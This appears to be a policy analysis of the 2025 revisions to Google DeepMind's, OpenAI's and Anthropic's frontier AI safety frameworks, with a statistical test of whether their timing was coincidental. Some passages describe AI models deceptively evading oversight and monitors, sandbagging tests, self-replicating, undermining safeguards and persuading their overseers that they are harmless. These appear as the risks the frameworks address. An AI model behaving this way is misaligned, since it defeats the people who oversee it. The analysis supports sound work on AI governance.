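# Why Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all revised their AI safety frameworks between February and May 2025

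## The three frameworks, the four revisions and the possible causes

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the world's most capable AI models, each publish a frontier safety framework. This is a set of rules for spotting dangerous capabilities in the company's most advanced ("frontier") models and for applying the safeguards those capabilities require. Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

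The three companies published four revisions of their AI safety frameworks between 4 February and 14 May 2025. The international AI Action Summit in Paris took place in the first week of that period, and a US administration opposed to much AI regulation had taken office two weeks before it began. It is not obvious whether either event contributed to the revisions. Companies also have ordinary reasons to revise their rules for a fast-changing technology.

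### How a framework works

The frameworks address very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies.

Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development if they are not ready. The standard example is a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Such a model would replace an expert adviser, and so greatly increase the number of people able to make one. The developer would then need two kinds of safeguards. It must prevent users from getting this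 advice out of the model, which is hard because people keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that lead a model to break its rules. It must also prevent outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse.

The "if" part is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Between February and May 2025, all three companies had a threshold for models that could help novices make weapons, but they defined it differently.

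- Anthropic's threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the comparison is with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. A model past this line must meet ASL-3, Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against misuse and against theft of the weights by non-state attackers.
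- OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI then requires tighter security, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company.
- Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The relevant one in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is significant help to a "low-resourced actor" that substantially increases the ability to cause a mass casualty event, compared with having no generative AI at all. Google DeepMind recommends the second security level on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. It also holds back general release until an internal body has approved a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced the risk far enough.

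Companies decide whether a model has crossed such a line by running evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do. Nobody can run the most direct test, which would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they produced a weapon. Developers therefore use easier proxies, such as questions about how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to manage the real task, but a good result is harder to interpret, so companies try to leave a margin. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations", with an alert level that is meant to trigger before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic runs full tests when a model is well ahead of the last one it fully tested, or when six months' worth of improvements in technique have accumulated. If it cannot show that the model is safely below the threshold, it treats the model as above it. OpenAI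 runs automated tests on every covered model and adds slower, expert-led "deep dives" where it wants more evidence.

The frameworks also differ in how firmly they commit each company to act if safeguards are not ready. Anthropic writes that as a last resort it would withdraw a released model or delete the weights. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, and to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind writes only that its response "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold.

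The companies make all of these judgements themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, before going ahead. At Google DeepMind, internal councils decide whether to approve response plans. Outside experts may advise or run tests, but none of the three frameworks gives them a veto.

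### Voluntary rules that each company could amend

In early 2025 the frameworks were voluntary. Companies began publishing them of their own accord in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All three developers had also signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which promised such frameworks before the Paris summit but had no legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 later required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

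None of the three companies needed a regulator's approval to revise its framework. Anthropic's procedure is the most formal. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text, with a change log, before it takes effect. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the company's leadership decides whether to adopt them. OpenAI also promises to review the whole document at least once a year. Google DeepMind promises periodic reviews without fixing an interval, and reserves the right to "change our approach and recommendations over time".

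All three companies had said from the start that they would revise their frameworks. OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework, a beta, a "living document". Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that Google DeepMind expected its rules to "evolve significantly". Anthropic lists "iterative" among the principles of its policy. A Carnegie Endowment paper (December 2024) likened frameworks of this kind to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company releases to learn what is wrong with it. It is therefore easy to explain why all three companies made revisions, but harder to explain why the revisions came so close together and took the form they did.

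### The 2025 window

Google DeepMind and Anthropic each keep a public list of versions with dates, and OpenAI dates its framework on the first page. Put together with the summit, they give this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event | Previous version | Time since previous version | Size of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Google DeepMind: FSF 2.0 | FSF 1.0, 17 May 2024 | 263 days | Major |
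| 10 and 11 February | Paris summit | – | – | – |
| 31 March | Anthropic: RSP 2.1 | RSP 2.0, 15 October 2024 | 167 days | Minor |
| 15 April | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 | Beta version, 18 December 2023 | 484 days | Major |
| 14 May | Anthropic: RSP 2.2 | RSP 2.1, 31 March 2025 | 44 days | Minor |

A major revision rewrites a framework's structure or thresholds, and a minor one amends particular passages. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. RSP 2.1 added a threshold and split another in two, which might look like more than an amendment, but it left the policy's structure alone, and Anthropic describes both of its 2025 revisions as minor. Anthropic's major rewrite, RSP 2.0, came out in October 2024, almost four months before this period began. The cluster therefore consists of one rewrite each by Google DeepMind and OpenAI and two smaller amendments by Anthropic, which is somewhat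 less striking than all three companies rewriting their safety rules in 100 days.

The gaps between versions also range from six weeks to sixteen months, so the companies were plainly not following a shared schedule of regular updates. OpenAI's gap is by far the longest, and under its new promise of a yearly review, it would have had to review its framework sooner.

The dates are also limited as evidence because they mark only when a text appeared or took effect. Drafting must have started earlier, perhaps months earlier for a major revision. An event in late January could have changed a sentence in a document published on 4 February, or moved its publication by a week, but it is much less likely to have prompted the revision.

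### Five candidate causes

Five explanations are worth testing against the record:

- Chance: each company revised its framework for its own reasons and on its own schedule, and the dates happened to fall close together.
- Deadlines: the Paris summit, or a date that a company had set for itself, gave it a reason to publish by a certain day. Google DeepMind, for instance, had aimed to have its first framework fully in force "by early 2025".
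- US politics: the new administration's turn against AI regulation may have lowered the cost of loosening a commitment, or the reward for keeping a strict one.
- Competition: rivals were releasing strong models quickly, and a company that bound itself more tightly than they did risked falling behind. All three frameworks in the window contain a competitor clause, a passage that lets the developer change its safeguards because of what rival developers do.
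- Lessons from use: the companies had by then applied their rules to real models and found out what worked, while newer models were coming closer to the thresholds.

These possible causes are not mutually exclusive. OpenAI gave four reasons for its April revision: models were getting close to dangerous capabilities, releases were becoming more frequent, more laboratories were building frontier models, and the field had gained experience. These reasons include both lessons from use and competition. A company could also find a fault in its rules after a year of testing, publish the revision in time for a summit, and change how firmly it words the revision because of a change of government.

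Each possible cause could have affected when a revision appeared, what it contained, or both. A cause affected timing if, without it, the same text would have come out in another month, and it affected content if, without it, the company would have published different words on the same day. Chance could explain only the clustering of dates, because a coincidence of schedules leaves each company with its own reasons for what it wrote. A summit also affects mainly dates, though a promise made to other governments and companies may specify what a document has to cover. Lessons from use mainly affect content, but they also affect timing once a model is about to cross a threshold and the safeguards for it are still vague. Politics and competition could plausibly affect both.

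Some apparent disagreements disappear once the timing of a revision is separated from the need for it. In Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), the reporter noted that FSF 2.0 came out ahead of the following week's summit in Paris. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, attributed the update in the same article to changes in the technology, namely models that gain ability by doing more computation while answering, and agents that use tools and carry out tasks for their users. Both explanations can be true. The summit might account for the release in the first week of February, and the new kinds of model for the need to revise the rules at all.

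Questions about timing and content also call for different evidence. For timing, the evidence is dates, deadlines announced in advance, and whether a company that had no deadline moved in the same weeks. For content, one has to compare each new text with the old one and with the reasons the company gave. Those reasons don't cover every change, so a company's change log is better evidence of what it wanted readers to notice than of everything it altered. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' frameworks, contains an example from just before the window. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with its safety procedures. *Silent Revision* classes the change to that sentence in RSP 2.0 as silent, with no account of it from Anthropic.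 RSP 2.1 still provides for pausing training in some circumstances.

A framework's wording is also an imperfect guide to what the company does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. When the old commitment was that vague, new wording may reflect a real change of policy or may only describe what the company was already doing.

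## What each revision changed

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each added safeguards that their first versions lacked and dropped some specific promises, mostly about testing. Anthropic changed much less. RSP 2.1 added thresholds that Anthropic had already promised to write, and version 2.2, six weeks later, only narrowed the range of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard covers.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 2.0

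In FSF 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) defined seven capability thresholds in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (R&D). It also set out five levels of security for model weights and four levels of restriction on what users could get out of a deployed model. But it had not yet decided which levels each threshold called for, and it listed this mapping as future work. Readers could not tell, for example, how well the company would guard a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

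In version 2.0, Google DeepMind did the security half of the mapping. It swapped its own security levels for RAND's, which run from 1, enough to stop amateurs, to 5, meant to withstand the most capable states. It then recommended a level for each of its five misuse thresholds:

| Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Substantially increase a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event | 2 |
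| Cyber autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations | 2 |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Cut the resources needed for high-impact attacks at least tenfold, compared with 2024 AI tools | 2 |
| Machine learning R&D uplift 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | 3 |
| Machine learning R&D autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI R&D at a competitive cost | 4 |

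The security levels depend on who might steal the model as well as on the harm it could do. Google DeepMind accepts that a leak of a model past the CBRN threshold could be highly damaging, but thinks that low-resourced actors probably couldn't steal one. This leaves out a more capable thief who then publishes the weights. Google DeepMind also argues that models that help with cyberattacks may help defenders too, so the net harm of a theft is unclear and doesn't justify security that slows innovation. It thinks exceptional security is justified for a model that automates AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use it to build something far more dangerous than the stolen model.

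Version 2.0's security recommendations are addressed to the whole industry, and Google DeepMind makes its own adoption of them depend partly on what other developers do. They refer to RAND's general principles and leave the concrete measures open. Version 1.0 had named specific measures, such as tamper-resistant workstations for developers with direct access to a model. At its top level, which Google DeepMind equated roughly with RAND's fifth, people would generally have no access to the weights. Version 2.0 does not assign RAND's fifth level to any capability, but version 1.0 had not assigned its top level to any either. The new text is therefore less detailed about security, but it commits the company to a view of where security is needed.

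Google DeepMind's rules for public release became stricter. Version 1.0 mentioned a safety case at only one of its four deployment levels. The company now asks for one at every misuse threshold, because it considers that all of these capabilities warrant the same process. Only "general" release, meaning release to the public without significant restrictions, depends on internal approval of the case, so a trial with selected users could go ahead without that approval. The company updates the case after release as new attacks come to light. The revision also dropped some details of the deployment level that had mentioned a safety case, including a preset limit on the number of incidents and some monitoring of large-scale use inside the company.

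Google DeepMind added a section on deceptive alignment, which it defines as AI systems purposefully undermining human control. Version 1.0 dealt with people misusing models, and listed misaligned AI as a possible later addition. The new section sets two thresholds for the "instrumental reasoning" that deceptive alignment would require. A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The remedy is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses. A model reaches the second threshold when this monitoring no longer suffices. Developers check for this with control evaluations, in which a red team tests whether the monitor would catch a model trying to do harm. Google DeepMind had no remedy for the second threshold and called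 finding one a subject of research.

Four other parts of version 1.0 went missing or became weaker:

- **The testing schedule.** Google DeepMind had aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique of version 1.0, describes a matching safety buffer: the tests had to give warning at least a sixfold increase ahead, so that no model could cross a threshold between rounds. In version 2.0 the company intends to test "regularly".
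- **The pause.** Under version 1.0, if a model set off the warning tests before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or else add measures such as more precise tests. Either way it had to ensure that no model crossed a threshold without suitable protection. In version 2.0, a pause is only a possibility. The new safety case makes up for much of this where public release is concerned, but not for further development.
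- **Autonomy.** Version 1.0 had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware. Google DeepMind dropped it, explaining in a footnote that the deceptive alignment section covers most of the advanced risk and that ordinary misuse of such a model would need no special deployment safeguards.
- **Expert bioweapons work.** Version 1.0 had one biological threshold for helping amateurs with known threats and another for helping experts develop new ones. Version 2.0 has a single threshold for low-resourced actors. It now also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is an extension, but a well-funded expert seeking a novel pathogen no longer has a threshold of their own.

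Google DeepMind's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), covers the security levels, the safety cases and deceptive alignment, but none of these four losses. The company doesn't explain in either the announcement or the framework why it abandoned the testing schedule.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1

RSP 2.0 had two capability thresholds, one for CBRN weapons and one for autonomous AI research. It said that Anthropic was still working out which capabilities would require ASL-4, the set of safeguards above ASL-3, and would add them to the policy. RSP 2.1 mostly carries out that promise.

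Anthropic added a new weapons threshold, CBRN-4, and renamed the existing one, which is about helping people with basic technical training, CBRN-3. A model crosses CBRN-4 if it can substantially improve the weapons development of a "moderately resourced" state programme that already has expert teams. In Anthropic's biology example, a team with the skills of recent PhD graduates could use the model to approximate a world-class state bioweapons team. Anthropic expects such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards, but in March 2025 it had not yet written down what those were.

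The old threshold for AI research contained two quite different capabilities. A model crossed it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by causing "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic separated these into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. It defines the acceleration numerically, as two years of average progress within one year. By its estimate, effective training compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, from three sources multiplied together:

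4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

Two such years in one would be 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounds to about a thousandfold.

The split made the requirements clearer, slightly tightening some and loosening others. In RSP 2.0, Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security for either capability and expected to also need protection against theft by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". In RSP 2.1, it required at least ASL-4 security for dramatic acceleration, but ASL-3 for the entry-level researcher, without mentioning anything higher. For the entry-level researcher, it also committed to writing an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own, which it had only expected to need in RSP 2.0.

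RSP 2.1 also requires Anthropic to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgrades to a new set of safeguards. This replaced a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic's reason is that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in matched groups, so defining a complete next level in advance adds complexity for little benefit. The old commitment was easier to check for an outsider, who would only need to see whether the tests existed on time. But Anthropic gave the change and its reason in the change log, whereas it had altered the sentence on pausing in RSP 2.0 without comment.

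Almost everything else stayed the same, including the CBRN-3 threshold, the content of the ASL-3 safeguards, the timing of tests, the rules on pausing and the clause about competitors. Under both versions, all the models Anthropic had on 31 March needed only ASL-2, the basic set of safeguards, so the revision changed the requirements only for future models.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2

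OpenAI rewrote more of its framework than the other two companies did. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had the company grade each model low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards, in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below.

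Version 2 begins with a rule for deciding which dangers belong in the framework at all. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework from Meta:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm is large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
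- Net new: the same actor could not have done this, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it.

Three areas qualify as Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these before each covered release and must have safeguards ready. It also created a lower tier of five Research Categories, for which it promises to develop threat models and tests but sets no High or Critical thresholds. These are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to this tier because the important expertise is classified and anyone building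 one also needs fissile material and special equipment. It split up the old autonomy category because it had a clear threat model for AI that speeds up AI research, but not yet for AI that copies itself and resists shutdown.

Expert readers disagreed most about the criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new text, accepted the nuclear change but objected to guarding only against dangers that OpenAI can name and measure, because a system smarter than its makers could cause harm by a route they had not listed. In particular, he thought autonomous replication was already too close to leave to research. He also regretted that version 2 omits the beta's process for finding "unknown unknowns", which was meant to deal with unlisted dangers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an assessment by AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety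 practices, welcomed the omission, arguing that the "unknown unknowns" category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. Mowshowitz is right that any list will miss some dangers, but a category that triggers no tests or safeguards offers little protection against them.

### From four levels to two

OpenAI removed the low and medium levels because it had not used them in its decisions. High now means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical means that it creates an unprecedented route to severe harm.

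This was a smaller change than some readers thought. They saw it as permission to release more dangerous models. In the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) contrasted the old refusal to release anything above medium risk with a new willingness to release high-risk models given suitable precautions. But the beta had already let OpenAI release a model that was highly capable in a dangerous area if safeguards brought its score down to medium, and limiting access to trusted users could count as such a safeguard. Even Mowshowitz, who called the change a large retreat on commitments, concluded that it made no functional difference.

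OpenAI changed how it decides whether safeguards are good enough. Under the beta version of its framework, it would rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. If the model now refused to help with a bioweapon, its score fell. AI Lab Watch calls this totally inadequate, because safeguards usually work when someone asks a dangerous question directly and fail when someone tries a jailbreak. OpenAI now describes the old method as flawed and has replaced it with a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a given release could lead to severe harm, matches each with protections, gives evidence that these work and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI acknowledges that the idea parallels a report Anthropic had introduced in RSP 2.0.

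The report must show that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI does not specify how much evidence would be sufficient. AI Lab Watch points out that the phrase would fit any dangerous capability at any level, so it commits the company to very little. It also points out that the biological threshold depends on meaningful help to novices without specifying whether that means nearly all novices or one in ten thousand.

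Version 2 also covers misaligned models in more detail than the beta, which had a single sentence about them. It describes safeguards against a model causing severe harm on its own, including when only OpenAI's staff are using it. But OpenAI clearly requires these safeguards only for a model with High cyber capability that it uses internally on a large scale. A model that reaches High in AI self-improvement needs only tighter security, which both expert readers found odd. They also doubted the evidence OpenAI would accept that a model is safe, which could include finding no sign of bad intentions in tests and past use. AI Lab Watch objects that a scheming model might misbehave so rarely that it would never do so in a test.

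OpenAI also changed some of its thresholds. In the beta, the critical level for autonomy included a model that could do AI research entirely on its own, such as finding and confirming a way to double compute efficiency. In version 2, Critical self-improvement requires a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that at least three generations of models would pass before OpenAI had observed the faster pace. OpenAI treats that pace as a lagging indicator and the superhuman agent as the leading one, but the threshold is still higher than in the beta. Mowshowitz thought the biological and chemical thresholds had improved and the cyber ones were essentially unchanged.

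### Persuasion leaves the framework

The beta version of OpenAI's framework had listed persuasion as a risk alongside weapons and cyberattacks. It rated models by the kind of human persuader they could replace at almost no cost. A medium-risk model was as persuasive as a typical op-ed from a reputable newspaper. A high-risk model matched a "country-wide change agent" who could dramatically affect elections, and a critical-risk model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

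In version 2, persuasion is neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, instead assigns it to rules for how models behave, restrictions on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that many of these problems need solutions from society as a whole and that persuasion does not fit its criteria for severe harm, but it does not specify which criterion persuasion fails. Some parts of the old category remain, since long-range autonomy includes social engineering and undermining safeguards includes deception.

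Goldman and Kahn found experts divided. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the removal a mistake while models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children and for people in authoritarian states. A safety researcher who asked for anonymity said that the risk is hard to test before release and vaguer than the risk of weapons, and that terms of service are a reasonable way to handle it. AI Lab Watch also agreed with the removal but was still somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

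Mowshowitz made the most developed case against removing persuasion from OpenAI's framework. As far as he could tell, persuasion failed only the last criterion, because people can usually correct the effects of propaganda later. But he argued that someone under the influence of a sufficiently persuasive system may not want to correct anything, and that the system could persuade its own overseers it was harmless. He agreed that the medium level belonged elsewhere. The dispute is therefore mainly about the top of the old scale, where monitoring use after release is least likely to help. The change also removes the most protection there, because the framework no longer includes any level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold back a model.

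Anthropic had left persuasion out of its commitments on the ground that nobody yet understood it well enough. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework after the 2025 window. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, lists it among the misuse risks the company covers, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

### Testing, fine-tuned models and outside checks

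In its beta framework, OpenAI promised tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. In version 2, it relies instead on automated tests before release, backed by deep dives. OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so testing has to keep up. Those advances also make a trigger based on training compute less useful, though OpenAI does not give this as a reason for dropping the trigger.

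Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed a less visible change, which concerns the testing of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow task, and it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. In the beta, OpenAI committed to testing versions of each model that it had fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse. In version 2, it commits to testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, and to adjusting its methods to the access that users will have. For example, it would fine-tune a model if it were going to release the weights. Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Goldman and Kahn report, though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

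The new rule makes some sense, because a fine-tuned version may overstate what users could do with a model they cannot fine-tune. OpenAI also counts a later decision to allow fine-tuning as a change that can require new tests. But anyone who stole the weights could fine-tune them however they liked. Anthropic, by contrast, assumes in its tests that theft is possible, and promises at least basic fine-tuning. The change may make little practical difference, because according to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI had never kept the old promise. Adler's complaint that OpenAI made the change quietly is stronger, because the change log describes this part of the revision as providing more detail and does not mention that a commitment had become narrower. Mowshowitz separately warned readers that the log was incomplete.

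OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside checks. Under the beta, qualified third parties were to audit the scorecard tests and the safeguards. Under version 2, outsiders test a model if OpenAI decides the release warrants it and suitable testers are available. AI Lab Watch calls this weaker but more honest, since OpenAI had also ignored the earlier commitment. The company gave its yearly safety drills lower priority than continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

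Both expert readers had mixed views. AI Lab Watch thought OpenAI was now thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together, but that the text was worded too loosely to constrain the company. Mowshowitz welcomed the clarity, but the new version still seemed to him "on net like a step backwards".

### Where the three companies moved together

The companies differed most clearly on weapons. In February, Google DeepMind widened its biological threshold to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic then added a threshold for expert state programmes, while Google DeepMind had just removed its threshold for expert biologists. In April, OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list.

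On two subjects, though, all three companies made similar changes. They gave more attention to AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind applied its highest security levels to it, Anthropic replaced one threshold with two, and OpenAI gave it a separate category. They also gave lower priority to AI that copies itself and survives independently. Anthropic did this first, in October 2024, when it turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also added material on misaligned models and dropped testing schedules tied to compute, while Anthropic kept its schedule.

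General pressure to loosen the rules could explain the dropped testing schedules and the softer language on pauses and audits. It would not explain why the same companies added rules on deceptive models, or why Google DeepMind began requiring safety cases before general release at every misuse threshold.

| Revision | Added | Removed or softened | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, FSF 2.0 | A security level for each misuse threshold; safety case before general release; deceptive alignment; chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Testing schedule; firmer wording on pauses; autonomy threshold; expert bioweapons threshold; concrete security measures | Early warning tests; periodic review without a fixed interval |
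| Anthropic, RSP 2.1 | Threshold for state weapons programmes; separate thresholds for two levels of AI research; duty to reconsider all thresholds when safeguards change | Commitment to define the next level's tests in advance; expectation of more than ASL-3 security for the lower AI research threshold | CBRN-3 threshold; ASL-3 safeguards; testing schedule; pause rules; governance |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Five criteria; Research Categories; Safeguards Reports; safeguards against misaligned models; more automated testing | Persuasion; unknown unknowns; low and medium levels; general rule on testing fine-tuned models; compute trigger; promise of outside audits; yearly drills | Broad cyber thresholds; halt at the Critical level without adequate safeguards; final decision with the chief executive, subject to the board |

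## How likely the clustering is by chance

Three companies that each revise a document occasionally will sometimes do so in the same few months by chance. How often that happens depends mainly on how often each company makes revisions. By 5 December 2026, Anthropic had made eight revisions, Google DeepMind three and OpenAI one, giving twelve from which to estimate these rates.

| Date | Revision | Days since previous version | Size |
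|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | 392 | Major |
| **4 February 2025** | **Google DeepMind, FSF 2.0** | 263 | Major |
| **31 March 2025** | **Anthropic, RSP 2.1** | 167 | Minor |
| **15 April 2025** | **OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2** | 484 | Major |
| **14 May 2025** | **Anthropic, RSP 2.2** | 44 | Minor |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, FSF 3.0 | 230 | Major |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.0 | 286 | Major |
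| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.1 | 37 | Minor |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, FSF 3.1 | 207 | Doubtful |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.2 | 27 | Minor |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.3 | 27 | Minor |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | 43 | Minor |

Bold type marks the 2025 window. The sizes mostly follow the companies' own numbering, in which a new whole number means a rewrite. Anthropic's four updates of 2026 were numbered as small changes, and they were small. Version 3.1 clarified some wording, 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews, and 3.3 and 3.4 each adjusted one threshold along with some procedures. FSF 3.1 is harder to classify. It is numbered as an amendment, and Google DeepMind put out no press release for it, but according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* it added a new lower tier of thresholds and merged two areas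 of risk into one.

### OpenAI's single revision

OpenAI's count matters most because one missed revision would double it. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the April 2025 text. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new laws, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

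In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework, but it did not issue a new text. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that a rewrite was in progress. Two weeks later, the framework link in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an announcement about a forthcoming model, still led to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report dated 17 November, still uses the Tracked Categories and the High and Critical levels of version 2. OpenAI's count is therefore one revision, though a second may come soon.

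### A model of random revisions

Suppose each company's chance of publishing a revision is the same every day, regardless of what the other companies do or how recently it last published one. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Each company can still have its own reasons for a revision, as long as they are unconnected with the other companies' reasons.

In this model, a company with an average of *r* revisions a day has the following chance of publishing at least one in a period of *t* days:

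1 − e^(−rt)

The estimate of *r* is the company's number of revisions divided by the number of days since its first framework appeared. As of 5 December 2026, that is 1,173 days for Anthropic, 932 for Google DeepMind and 1,083 for OpenAI. The 2025 window is 99 days long, from the first revision to the last.

| Company | Revisions ÷ days | Expected number in 99 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
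| Anthropic | 8 ÷ 1,173 | 0.675 | 49.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 3 ÷ 932 | 0.319 | 27.3% |
| OpenAI | 1 ÷ 1,083 | 0.091 | 8.7% |

Since the companies act independently in the model, the chance that all three publish a revision in the same 99 days is the product of the last column:

0.491 × 0.273 × 0.087 ≈ 0.012, or about 1%

This low probability overstates the evidence against coincidence because it applies to a window fixed in advance. Nobody had singled out 4 February to 14 May 2025 before the revisions appeared, and those dates are simply when the first and last revisions in the cluster were published. If the three companies had revised their frameworks close together in autumn 2024 or summer 2026 instead, people would be asking the same question about those months. A fair calculation has to count all the clusters that would have looked equally striking.

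### Allowing the window to fall anywhere

OpenAI revised its framework only once, so any cluster of all three companies must include that revision. The calculation therefore assumes that OpenAI published one revision at some point, and measures how often Google DeepMind and Anthropic would publish revisions close enough to it for all three to fit into a 99-day window.

The relevant period is the 99 days before OpenAI's revision and the 99 days after it. Google DeepMind's revisions can fall there in three ways:

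| Google DeepMind publishes a revision | Chance of this | Chance that Anthropic then completes a window | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both before and after OpenAI, within 99 days each way | 0.273 × 0.273 = 0.074 | 0.741 | 0.055 |
| On one side only | 2 × 0.273 × 0.727 = 0.397 | 0.636 | 0.253 |
| On neither side | 0.727 × 0.727 = 0.529 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **0.308** |

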